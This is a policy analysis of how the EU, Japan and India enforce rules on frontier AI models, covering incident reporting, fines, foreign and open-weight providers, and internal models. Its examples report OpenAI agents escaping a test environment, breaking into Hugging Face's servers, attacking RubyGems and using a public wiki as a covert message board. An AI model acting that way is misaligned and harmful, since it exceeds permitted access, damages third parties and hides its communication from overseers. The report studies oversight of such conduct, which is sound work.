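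Meta and other companies that rejected the Code's safety chapter have no fixed deadline for reporting incidents. One of them could argue that three weeks was not an undue delay, although the AI Office would probably compare the delay with the Code's deadlines. The AI Act sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, generally 15 days and less for deaths and infrastructure failures, but these will matter only once the high-risk rules apply.

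### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, escaped a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was the first documented case of its kind, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI confirmed the intrusion publicly before the end of the month. It is unclear whether the AI Office had already received a report from OpenAI or learned of the intrusion from the news. The reporting duty had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

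It is also hard to say whether the Act required a report. There is no sign that anyone died or that critical infrastructure failed, so the answer might depend on whether breaking into a company's servers counts as serious harm to property under the Act's definition. The Code is clearer because it sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if the breach was serious enough, it had five days to report it after learning that its models were responsible.

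On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen considers this omission important because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the agents for weeks.

If OpenAI filed the report in August, the authority knew before the public did, as legislators intended. Publicity, rather than the duty to report, may have prompted the filing if it came on 6 September. The Commission could settle the question by publishing the date of each report with a one-line description, which need not reveal trade secrets or security flaws.

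On 11 September, researchers published an account of an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers. If OpenAI had known about the attack since May, it had more than three months to report it. If it had not known, its monitoring had failed, and no deadline under the Code had started.

### Requests, complaints and a warning

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's 2 December article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know the date, as a lawyer who represents model providers. Cornelißen says the requests went to more than 30 recipients at the end of August.

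Mätzler found the requests, titled "Simple request for information", less simple than the title suggested. They showed that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or carried systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

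Regnier said that some requests concerned safety and security and others copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, only that it was in close contact with both.

In May, Christoph suggested writing to every signatory of the Code soon after the powers began, to make requests routine and find gaps before they became accepted practice. The AI Office acted as promptly as Christoph had hoped but concentrated on different companies. Formal requests are reasonable for companies that have not been talking to it. However, the companies in informal contact include some of the most capable developers, and under Article 101 they can be penalised for misleading answers to a formal request but not for misleading remarks in a conversation. The AI Office should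 therefore put its most important questions to them formally too.

The AI Office also has a Complaint Tool, which any person or company can use to report the provider of an AI system that the office supervises, according to the European Commission. People who work with providers of systems or models can use a separate Whistleblower Tool, and the office promises to keep their reports confidential. An employee who knows that a laboratory skipped its hacking tests can use this tool to report it. Members of the public have no equally obvious way to report a suspected fault in a model, as opposed to a chatbot or other finished product. This gap matters less because outsiders can rarely tell whether a laboratory did its tests.

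At the Commission's press briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier added that the Commission could assess models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

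The warning had no legal effect. Cornelißen's timeline, which ends on the day of the warning, includes no order or fine. According to the timeline, by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Those tests could give the AI Office useful evidence, but Cornelißen does not describe them as a formal evaluation under Article 92.

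The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act suggests how long the later steps might take. That law's duties for very large platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed later by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that the early proceedings persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, 28 months after the duties began. At the same pace, the Commission would first fine a model provider in December 2028. A laboratory could release several generations of models in that time, so for now the information requests and any binding commitments matter more than the fines.

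### The size of the evaluation unit

Stan reports that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The first figure covers one unit and the second covers all supervision of these models, but the gap is large enough that this difference probably doesn't explain it.

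As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 36 people works 44 weeks a year, which gives the unit 1,584 weeks of work. Suppose also that reading one model's safety report critically and checking its main results takes one person ten weeks. Doing this for 40 models a year would take 400 weeks, about a quarter of the total. Doing it for 150 would take 1,500 weeks and leave almost nothing for evaluations, incidents or whistleblower reports. Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the number of models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028 includes 150.

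The unit has some outside help from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that had held its first meeting by August. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, also advises the AI Office on testing models. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and the laboratories need the same people for the outside tests the Code requires.

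Since the AI Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises many AI systems, so a dispute over a chatbot's labelling could take staff away from testing a model's hacking ability. Thirty-six people can probably watch the few leading developers closely if they neglect most of the others. That would be defensible, because the leading developers train the most capable models, but the AI Office would be slow to notice a dangerous model from a company it wasn't watching.

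### Japan's steps from report to penalty

In January 2025, Jiji Press reported that the Japanese government had decided to leave penalties and improvement orders out of its original AI bill. The government planned instead to investigate serious cases, advise the businesses responsible and publish their names. Some companies later refused to cooperate with an inquiry under Article 16, and the 2026 drafts would add most of the powers left out of the original bill.

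Under the working group's outline, a laboratory would have to report grave harm involving its covered model to the government, for example if a criminal used the model to shut down the records of a hospital in Osaka. Officials could also demand information, including when grave harm was only likely, perhaps because someone had published a way around the model's refusals. The working group calls it "indispensable" for the government to be able to collect information quickly in such cases, but the published accounts of its outline include no deadline for reports.

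IT之家, relaying Kyodo, reports that officials would first recommend improvements if they thought the laboratory's safety measures inadequate. If the laboratory ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act, and if it still refused, it would face a penalty. In the report's examples of safety measures, a provider would have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from overstepping its limits by, for example, breaking into another company's servers. The server example closely resembles the Hugging Face intrusion.

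Accounts of the drafts differ on when a company can be punished. 日本時事新聞 quotes the outline of 18 November as favouring penalties for companies that do not comply with recommendations or demands for reports, but the same outline's list of legal provisions refers to breaches of reporting duties and orders. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, on the government's later outline, mentions punishment only for businesses that disobey orders. The later version is fairer, because punishing a company for declining a recommendation would make the recommendation in effect an order and take away the company's chance to explain why officials were wrong.

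The drafts would also expand AISI's role. Faisal reports that AISI would judge whether a provider's safeguards were adequate, advice officials would need before they could recommend anything useful. But the listed provisions include no power like Article 92's to demand access to a model. AISI could still test a public service as an ordinary customer, which is how many attackers would use it, but could not insist on testing a version that does not refuse requests. Testing that version would show more clearly what a thief could do with stolen weights.

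IT之家 reported in November that the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year. Faisal expects the bill to go to the Diet in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

### Maximum fines compared

The only reported figures on penalties also come from Faisal. A business that disobeyed an order could be fined up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), and individuals could face up to a year in prison. The government could inspect companies' premises, name companies that ignored recommendations or orders publicly, and penalise false reports.

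The Jiji Press and Kyodo accounts mention penalties but no amounts, prison terms or inspections. The working group's outline did not specify the type or size of the penalties either. These details need confirmation.

The figures are plausible, though, because drafters could easily have copied the scale of penalties in Japan's law on personal information. That law already allows a year in prison for a person who disobeys certain orders from the privacy regulator, and a fine of up to ¥100 million for the company. The proposal that Tonomura and colleagues published in 2024 included inspections.

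The table shows the maximum penalties for a provider with worldwide turnover of €50 billion, assuming one euro is worth $1.17. The Californian figure comes from the comparison that Japanese officials gave the working group.

| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine | Amount for this provider | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €1.5 billion | 3% |
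| California | $1 million | About €855,000 | 0.0017% |
| Japan, as reported by Faisal | ¥100 million | About €537,000 | 0.0011% |

The maximum EU fine is about 2,800 times the reported Japanese one. With revenue of about €95,000 a minute, the provider would take in enough to cover the Japanese fine in less than six minutes and the EU fine in 11 days. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, but a tenth of the EU maximum would still be €150 million.

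A fixed maximum fine is hardest on small companies. For a Japanese developer with annual sales of ¥500 million, ¥100 million is a fifth of revenue. The EU formula has a similar problem, since €15 million is three times the turnover of a company with annual sales of €5 million. The EU requirement that fines be proportionate should protect such a company.

A fine of ¥100 million alone would not deter a company of this size. Being publicly named could cost a provider more than the fine, because it might lose contracts with public bodies and cautious businesses if it openly defied the Japanese government. The prison term could be a stronger deterrent still. A company might pay ¥100 million to keep a profitable feature, but its manager in Tokyo is unlikely to accept a year in prison for it. That threat is weaker against a provider with nobody in Japan.

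Japan could also set a larger fine. Under its 2024 law on competition in smartphone software, the competition authority can charge a company 20% of the relevant sales in Japan. A provider with €1 billion of such sales would owe €200 million. The government may have good reasons to start with lower penalties for AI, such as attracting developers, but Japanese legal tradition does not prevent it from setting penalties high enough to matter to a large foreign company.

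### Direct and indirect penalties

In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider for negligently failing to assess a serious risk or for ignoring an official demand. The Japanese working group wants only the second kind of penalty, which it calls indirect. It rejects direct penalties for what companies do, or fail to do, in developing and using AI.

There is a good argument for penalising companies only when they disobey an order, as long as the law states the safety duty in a single line. A company cannot know in advance how many hacking tests a court would consider enough, and it would be unfair to punish it for guessing wrong. An order tells the company what it has to do. Disobedience is also much easier to prove than inadequate safety work, which would require experts to argue about test methods.

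Indirect penalties may also make companies more open. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its model helped an attacker because an engineer had switched off a filter. If the laboratory could be punished only for refusing to cooperate, it could explain what had gone wrong, and officials could warn other developers. But its report would be close to a confession if carelessness were itself an offence, and its lawyers would advise it to write as little as possible.

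The weakness is that a company can neglect safety until somebody orders it to stop. Suppose adequate safeguards cost *c* a year and officials take *t* years to notice that a laboratory has none. Under indirect penalties, the laboratory saves *c × t*, obeys the order when it comes and pays no fine. Under direct penalties, it also has to consider the probability *p* that the authority will discover and punish the neglect with a fine *F*. Neglect then saves money only if

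c × t > p × F

If the safeguards cost €20 million a year and officials take three years to act, the laboratory saves €60 million by neglecting them. With the full EU fine of €1.5 billion, neglect loses money on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 4%. With a fine of €150 million, that chance would have to exceed 40%, which an evaluation unit of 36 people might not achieve. Direct penalties therefore deter much better in theory, but this advantage depends on the Commission being willing to impose large fines, which it has yet to show. Lawsuits and loss of reputation also discourage neglect under either system.

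In practice, enforcement may also begin in much the same way in both systems. A European laboratory that answers the AI Office's questions and offers good commitments may never be fined for past neglect of its duties. But it has no guarantee of this, whereas a Japanese provider that obeyed every order could count on avoiding a penalty for past neglect.

Indirect penalties are also slow. If officials allowed two weeks to answer a demand for information, four weeks to follow a recommendation and two weeks to obey an order, eight weeks would pass before any penalty was possible, and attackers could use the model throughout. Members of the working group had raised the idea of emergency orders, but the outline's list of provisions does not include them. A power to order temporary safeguards at once would deal with the delay, and officials could use it without accusing the company of an offence.

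Direct penalties would still be fair for duties that legislators can define precisely, such as reporting a serious attack within five days of learning about it or keeping test results. A court can decide whether a company met these duties without deciding how safe its model should have been.

The Japanese drafts may already partly do this, because the outline of 18 November lists penalties for breaching reporting duties, which include a duty to report grave harm. The bill will cover the most important case of concealment if it punishes a provider for failing to make that report without being asked. If it punishes only a refusal to answer officials, a company that hides an attack will risk no penalty until officials hear about the attack from someone else.

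## Foreign, open-weight and unreleased models

Orders and fines work best against a company that has local staff and runs its model on its own servers. Officials know whom to contact, and the company can change the model quickly. Enforcement is much harder when the provider has no local office, has published the weights, or uses the model only internally.

### Selling into the EU from abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Omnibus left this rule in place. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge, so a single EU customer is enough to bring a foreign developer under the Act.

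The model can also enter the EU market as part of another company's product. Suppose the Singapore laboratory sells only to a software company in Brazil, which builds a recruitment tool and sells it to a French supermarket chain. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the model is placed on the EU market when the tool is, and the laboratory is the model's provider. If the laboratory's terms clearly exclude the EU, the Brazilian company is instead the provider of both the model and the tool, and has to summarise the model's training data without having seen it.

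This stops laboratories from avoiding the Act by selling through intermediaries, but it can put the duties on the company least able to meet them. It is also only the Commission's interpretation, set out in guidelines that are not legally binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* points out. A court could therefore decide that a laboratory with no European customers has placed nothing on the European market.

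Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose AI model on the market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the agreement and inform the AI Office, according to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

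The representative gives officials a contact in Europe and possibly an early warning. But it doesn't have the provider's money or control the model, and when it resigns, the AI Office loses its local contact at the time it needs one. Because the provider pays the representative, the representative also has a commercial reason to delay reporting it.

A provider that appoints no representative risks a restriction on its model and a fine. Friedl (2025) adds that representatives can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. That is right for representatives of providers of high-risk systems, but Article 101, which governs fines for general-purpose models, mentions only providers, so a model provider's representative seems to risk much less.

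### Japan's test of domestic use

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not mention foreign companies. Discussions in the Diet indicated that it should apply to them too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. That has made little difference so far, because the Act has no penalties.

In its outline of November 2026, the working group reasons that a Japanese law should cover only services that could cause grave harm in Japan, and that a company must be able to recognise that it has duties. The law would therefore take account of how much people in Japan use a service. According to 日本時事新聞, foreign services with a certain level of use should "naturally" come under the law, but the working group has not set the level.

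A minimum level of use has a practical advantage over the EU's test. A small Canadian company with 200 Japanese customers might block them all if it had to study Japanese law first. Under the outline, it could probably keep serving them. The disadvantage is that the company might fall below the minimum even if one of its customers were planning an attack.

Neither law's test for coverage depends on where the victim is. Criminals in a third country could attack a hospital in Osaka or Lyon with a model that has no customers in Japan or the EU. The Japanese law would probably not apply to the model's provider, because almost nobody in Japan uses the service, and the AI Act would not apply because the provider never placed the model on the EU market. Criminal law would still apply to the attackers, but officials would have to ask the provider's government for help with the model.

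Published accounts of the Japanese drafts mention no duty to appoint a representative. Japan already requires foreign telecommunications companies to name one, so the drafters have a domestic example. Without such a duty, officials might have to send a demand for information to a general email address and wait a long time before they could show that the provider had ignored it.

### Providers with no local assets

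If the Singapore laboratory ignored an order, the Commission could fine it, but courts rarely collect another country's regulatory fines. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company with no office in the EU, more than €90 million in total, and Clearview has largely ignored them. The threat of a Japanese prison sentence would also do little to deter a manager who never visits Japan.

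Officials can instead put pressure on companies within their reach, such as app stores, cloud services and businesses that have built the model into their products. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores of Apple and Google, which have substantial business in Italy, but anyone could still download the weights of its models.

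Orders under Article 93 of the AI Act are addressed to the model's provider, so the Commission would probably need national authorities or other laws to act against app stores and business customers. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that offshore developers face "no meaningful consequences" for ignoring Brussels. This is about right for a developer that gives its model away and wants nothing from Europe, but too strong for one that wants European business customers, who will need its documentation for their own compliance.

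Uneven enforcement also distorts competition, as members of the Japanese working group and SB Intuitions feared. Suppose safety tests cost ¥300 million a year. A developer in Tokyo has to pay for them, while a foreign rival with no office in Japan can skip them and charge less. If customers then move to the rival, the law has made the average model in use less safe.

The worry is smaller for the companies the bill seems to target, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have Japanese subsidiaries. But a subsidiary that sells subscriptions may not have the test results officials want. According to IT之家, Kyodo reported that it was still unresolved how to protect Japanese users if the law covers American model companies.

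A provider can also leave a market. If it earns a yearly profit of €50 million in the EU and €3 million in Japan, it will accept duties that cost €5 million a year in the EU, but it will leave Japan if duties there cost the same. Japan therefore has more reason than the EU to keep duties cheap for foreign providers, for example by accepting reports they have already written for other governments, as Anthropic suggested.

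Much of the burden of a withdrawal would fall on local customers, who would have to test a replacement, rewrite some of their software and perhaps accept a worse model. Officials would find it hard to impose that burden over missing paperwork, and a provider with many local customers knows this. Officials' threat to have a model withdrawn is most credible when the danger is obvious or good substitutes exist.

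### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts some open-source providers from writing technical documentation and informing downstream companies (Article 53), and from appointing a representative (Article 54). They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. The distinction is sensible because people can learn a good deal about how a model works from its published weights and design details, but almost nothing about which copyrighted works it was trained on.

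An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if the provider also publishes its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider must not charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how these conditions apply. The table applies where the provider has published everything required and the model does not carry systemic risk.

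| Terms of release | Exempt under the guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Anyone may use and change the model if they credit the developer | Yes |
| Free weights, with optional paid support | Yes |
| Free weights, with reasonable limits on uses that endanger public safety | Yes |
| Research use only | No |
| Free for universities, but businesses pay | No |
| Companies with very many users need separate permission | No |

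Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 falls in the last row because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Few companies are that large, but even the smallest model released on those terms would lose the exemption.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face may be liable under the Act, even though it is meant not to interfere with science. Most academics avoid the duties for general-purpose models because they train below the compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Reaching it takes about 69,000 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At €2 an hour, that costs about €140,000, which a well-funded university group could afford. The group could argue that it was not acting commercially. It could also qualify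 for the open-source exemption, but would then still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

Cerqueira Da Costa objects that providers declare their own compliance and regulators cannot verify it. This is only partly true, since anyone can read a licence or see that a summary is missing. Unless, a company that builds products on other developers' models, reports in *Model access is a supply chain* (2026) that in August the AI Office put questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had published no summary. It is much harder to check whether a published summary is true, or whether a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP stayed below 10^25.

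An open-weight model loses its exemption if it carries systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model above the threshold must meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, including testing and incident reports, unless it persuades the Commission to exclude the model. The exemption should end there, because publishing the weights lets a downstream company see how the model is built but does not reduce the danger of an attack.

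### Why a recall fails

The Commission can order the recall of an open-weight model, but the developer cannot carry it out. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and copies in 23 minutes at 100 megabytes a second. If 20,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% deleted it when asked, 200 would still have copies, and any of them could share it with everyone else.

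Criminals would be overrepresented among the 1% who keep their copies. Hospitals, banks and the recruitment software company would delete the model because they obey the law, while a criminal would have no reason to. A recall would still make the model harder to find and stop businesses from building on it, which would help with a fault such as vulnerability to hidden instructions in CVs. But it would do little about deliberate misuse, and honest users would lose the model.

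Officials need to see the evidence on open-weight models before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office may receive the report only on release day. That matters less for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still restrict it. For open-weight models, the Code should ask for the report at least a month before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

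The Japanese drafts may not cover a laboratory that publishes a model's weights but runs no service, because they put duties on "AI service providers". A Japanese cloud company that let customers use the model would count as a provider, and might then have the main safety duty for a model whose training it never saw. It could filter requests and monitor accounts, but these measures would not affect anyone who had downloaded the weights.

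Google has asked for safety standards that cover every provider, including those that release open-weight models. Such standards would help to close this gap. A model that can plan an attack is at least as dangerous when nobody can monitor its users.

However, the same standard can't always require the same measures. The developer of an open-weight model cannot block accounts or filter requests on other people's machines, but it can remove dangerous material from the training data, test whether further training brings the dangerous skill back, or keep the most capable version private. A law that required every developer to monitor accounts would effectively ban publishing capable models. A government that wants such a ban should decide on it openly.

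Members of the working group also asked about open-weight models whose developers are unknown, which are an even harder case. Someone might upload a model under a false name, or combine several published models without saying which. 日本時事新聞 reports the question but no answer, and the later outline does not include one.

The EU has no good answer to anonymous developers either. When a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the Commission's guidelines treat the developer, not the repository, as the provider, so if the developer is anonymous, the AI Office has nobody to question or fine. Governments could still have their safety institutes test popular anonymous models and publish warnings, and could require repositories to remove any model that gets a warning. Removing a model within hours would prevent many downloads without anyone having to find the developer.

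### Models that never leave the company

According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 revealed that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The best-known case of unexpected behaviour by an AI model therefore involved a model that OpenAI did not sell.

AI laboratories often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its release, and laboratories increasingly use new models to help build the next ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the frontier AI rules that governments enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that they vary widely in whether they cover internal use. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, whereas the EU AI Act does not expressly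 do so.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, argues that the Act can nevertheless reach many internal models. The main argument has four steps:

1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU.
2. Article 3 defines putting into service to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union".
3. A model needs software, tools and permissions to do useful work, so a company that uses one internally has almost always built it into a system.
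4. According to recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

A laboratory that gives engineers in its Paris office a coding assistant built on an unreleased model would then have the same duties as if it had sold the model. Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that a provider places a model on the market simply by using it in its own business, but finds it less persuasive. This reading would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which legislators evidently meant to keep separate.

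The fourth step is the weakest. For models, as opposed to systems, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, and the link to internal use comes from recital 97. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo relies on this principle to reject a generous reading of a different recital, and a laboratory's lawyers could use it to argue against relying on recital 97.

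Recital 97 also contains an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines similarly list a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo quotes this example without the condition, which makes it seem to support the argument more than it does.

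A model that ranks a laboratory's job applicants clearly affects people's rights. A model that writes half the code for the laboratory's next chatbot is arguably essential to a product. A model that tests research ideas that may never lead to a product probably isn't, though the most worrying experiments could easily fall into this last group.

The Act also has exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reads this as covering the period before any internal or external use, so training would be exempt but daily use by staff would not. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

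Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly and borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law. That law treats small experiments under controlled conditions as scientific research, and work on scaling up production as product development. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not an agent that helps build the next commercial model.

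This is a sensible place to draw the line, but a court might draw it elsewhere. The chemicals law sets a limit of one tonne a year, which has no obvious equivalent in computing. The EU's data protection law supports a broader reading, since one of its recitals interprets scientific research to include technological development and privately funded work.

The Act's territorial scope may leave the biggest gap. If a laboratory lets only its staff in San Francisco use a model, it has not put the model into service in the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so sending the results to colleagues in Paris might bring the system under it. But the laboratory could avoid that by denying its European staff access to both the model and its results.

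The Commission's guidelines offer a simpler way to cover some internal models, because they treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after release. If a laboratory sells one version and keeps a more capable one for its researchers, the existing duties arguably cover both. It is unclear from the available accounts of the Hugging Face incident whether OpenAI's research model shared its initial training run with a product. The AI Office should ask, because a shared run would make the uncertain argument about internal use unnecessary.

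Japan's working group has not decided whether to regulate research and development. Its outline puts duties only on those who provide services, so the bill might not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. Kyodo's example of a safety measure under the bill was preventing an AI from breaking into another company's servers. In the real case of such a break-in, an internal model played the largest part.

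The drafters could fix this without regulating research in general. Once a company offers a covered service in Japan, the law could require it to report grave harm caused by any of its models, including unreleased ones. Google wants no duties before release, but a duty to report an intrusion that had already happened would be hard to oppose.

### Text, guidance and open questions

The table groups the cases by what decides them. Japan has not enacted any of its drafts, so "draft" is the strongest status in its column.

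| Case | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign provider sells directly to local customers | Text: covered | Draft: covered above an unset level of use |
| Foreign model arrives inside another company's product | Guidance: covered; the provider depends on the laboratory's terms | Draft: the upstream provider should take the safety measures, with caution about the same duties for the company that builds the AI in |
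| Local representative | Text: required, with an open-source exemption | Nothing yet |
| Open-source exemption | Text, with guidance on licences | Nothing yet |
| Open-weight model from an unknown developer | Nothing yet | Question raised, no answer |
| Internal version of a model already on sale | Guidance: probably covered | Nothing yet |
| Separate internal model used by staff in the EU or Japan | Disputed; guidance covers some uses | Left open |
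| Separate internal model used only abroad | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The EU's Court of Justice could overturn any of the entries that rest on guidance, but only once a dispute reaches it. For internal models, that could take a long time, because the AI Office can't open a case about a model it doesn't know exists.

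## India: guidelines and existing law without duties on models

India tried a rule close to model-level regulation in March 2024, while the EU's AI Act was awaiting its final votes. The government dropped the rule after two weeks, and in November 2025 it settled on voluntary guidelines and existing law. By July 2026 officials were talking about an AI law, but five months later they had not even published a consultation paper.

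### The permission rule of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent an advisory to online platforms. It required them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an under-tested or unreliable AI model, to label the model's output as possibly unreliable, and to report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done to comply. The week before, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

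The advisory was close to a model-level rule because the need for permission depended on how well the model had been tested, not on its intended use. Every language model is unreliable to some degree, and the ministry did not explain how much testing was enough, who would decide or how long a decision would take. The requirement seemed to apply to a two-person start-up with a homework helper as well as to Google.

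Start-up founders objected at once. Within days a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the advisory was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirement to obtain permission. The legal basis for requiring permission had been doubtful, since a ministry can remind platforms of their duties under the Information Technology Act (IT Act) but can hardly create a licensing system through an advisory.

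This episode is weak evidence against model-level rules. The advisory had no threshold, no definition of a covered model and no test that a company could pass, so it gives little indication of how a rule with all three would have worked.

### What the 2025 guidelines ask of developers

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* began with an advisory group that the government set up in 2023. A first draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, and a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the final version, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. The committee took its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank:

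- trust is the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

Most governments would accept nearly all of these. The third is more distinctive. The committee explains that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". The committee also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, which would ordinarily rule out a measure like the March 2024 advisory.

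The recommendations fall under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. On regulation, the committee gives examples of harms that existing law already covers. The IT Act and the criminal code apply to a fraudster who impersonates somebody with a deepfake, and the data protection law applies to a developer who trains a model on personal data without consent.

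The committee also found gaps in existing law. Indian law forbids doctors to tell parents the sex of a foetus, because some would abort girls. An AI model that reads medical scans could also reveal the sex, so the committee wants the government to review that law. The example suits India's preference for governing applications, because the same model might find tumours in other patients, and Parliament can forbid the one harmful use while still allowing the others.

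The committee favours graded liability, which would depend on a company's function, the level of risk and how careful the company was. If a recruitment tool ranked women below equally qualified men, a court might consider whether the laboratory had disclosed known biases, whether the software company had tested its rankings, and whether the supermarket had ignored complaints. The idea is sensible, but the committee leaves the details to later work, so the three companies cannot yet predict how liability would be divided among them.

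The committee recommends that developers publish transparency reports on the risk of harm to people in India, and give regulators any sensitive parts in confidence. It also recommends that they adopt voluntary codes and standards, set up a way for people to complain, and consider technical tools such as automated checks for bias. It suggests rewarding companies that do this with benefits such as certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products with some legal immunity. These rewards might appeal to an Indian start-up, but a laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue probably wouldn't change its release plans to get a certificate.

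None of this creates a new legal duty. The developer must comply with existing laws that apply to it and, when a regulator asks, show that it has done so. If it never tested its model for hacking ability, it would not break any rule in the guidelines.

The committee lists severe risks, including loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its main remedy for loss of control is to have people review AI decisions at critical points, with automatic cut-offs where events move too fast for a person, as in high-speed trading. These safeguards apply to finished applications, so they would do little about an unreleased model that broke out of its developer's test environment.

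An AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, with advice from a committee of experts. India's AI Safety Institute (AISI) would do research, test systems and draft standards. Sector regulators would keep the power to enforce. The guidelines do not give AISI a right to demand access to a model, so a laboratory could refuse to have its model tested.

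### Where Indian law is binding

India's most specific binding rules on AI concern deepfakes. MeitY notified amendments to its IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. According to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), the amendments define synthetic content as AI-made or altered audio and images that appear real, and exclude routine editing and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms must remove such content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it.

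A service that lets people create synthetic images, video or audio must label this content prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent marker showing its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. The October 2025 draft required a label covering at least a tenth of the picture, but the ministry dropped the fixed size. It has since proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video.

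These labelling rules apply to services and platforms, not to the models behind them. If a Mumbai company builds a video app on a foreign laboratory's model, the company must add the labels. The rules also don't cover text, so a recruitment tool's written assessment of a candidate needs no label, even if it badly misrepresents her.

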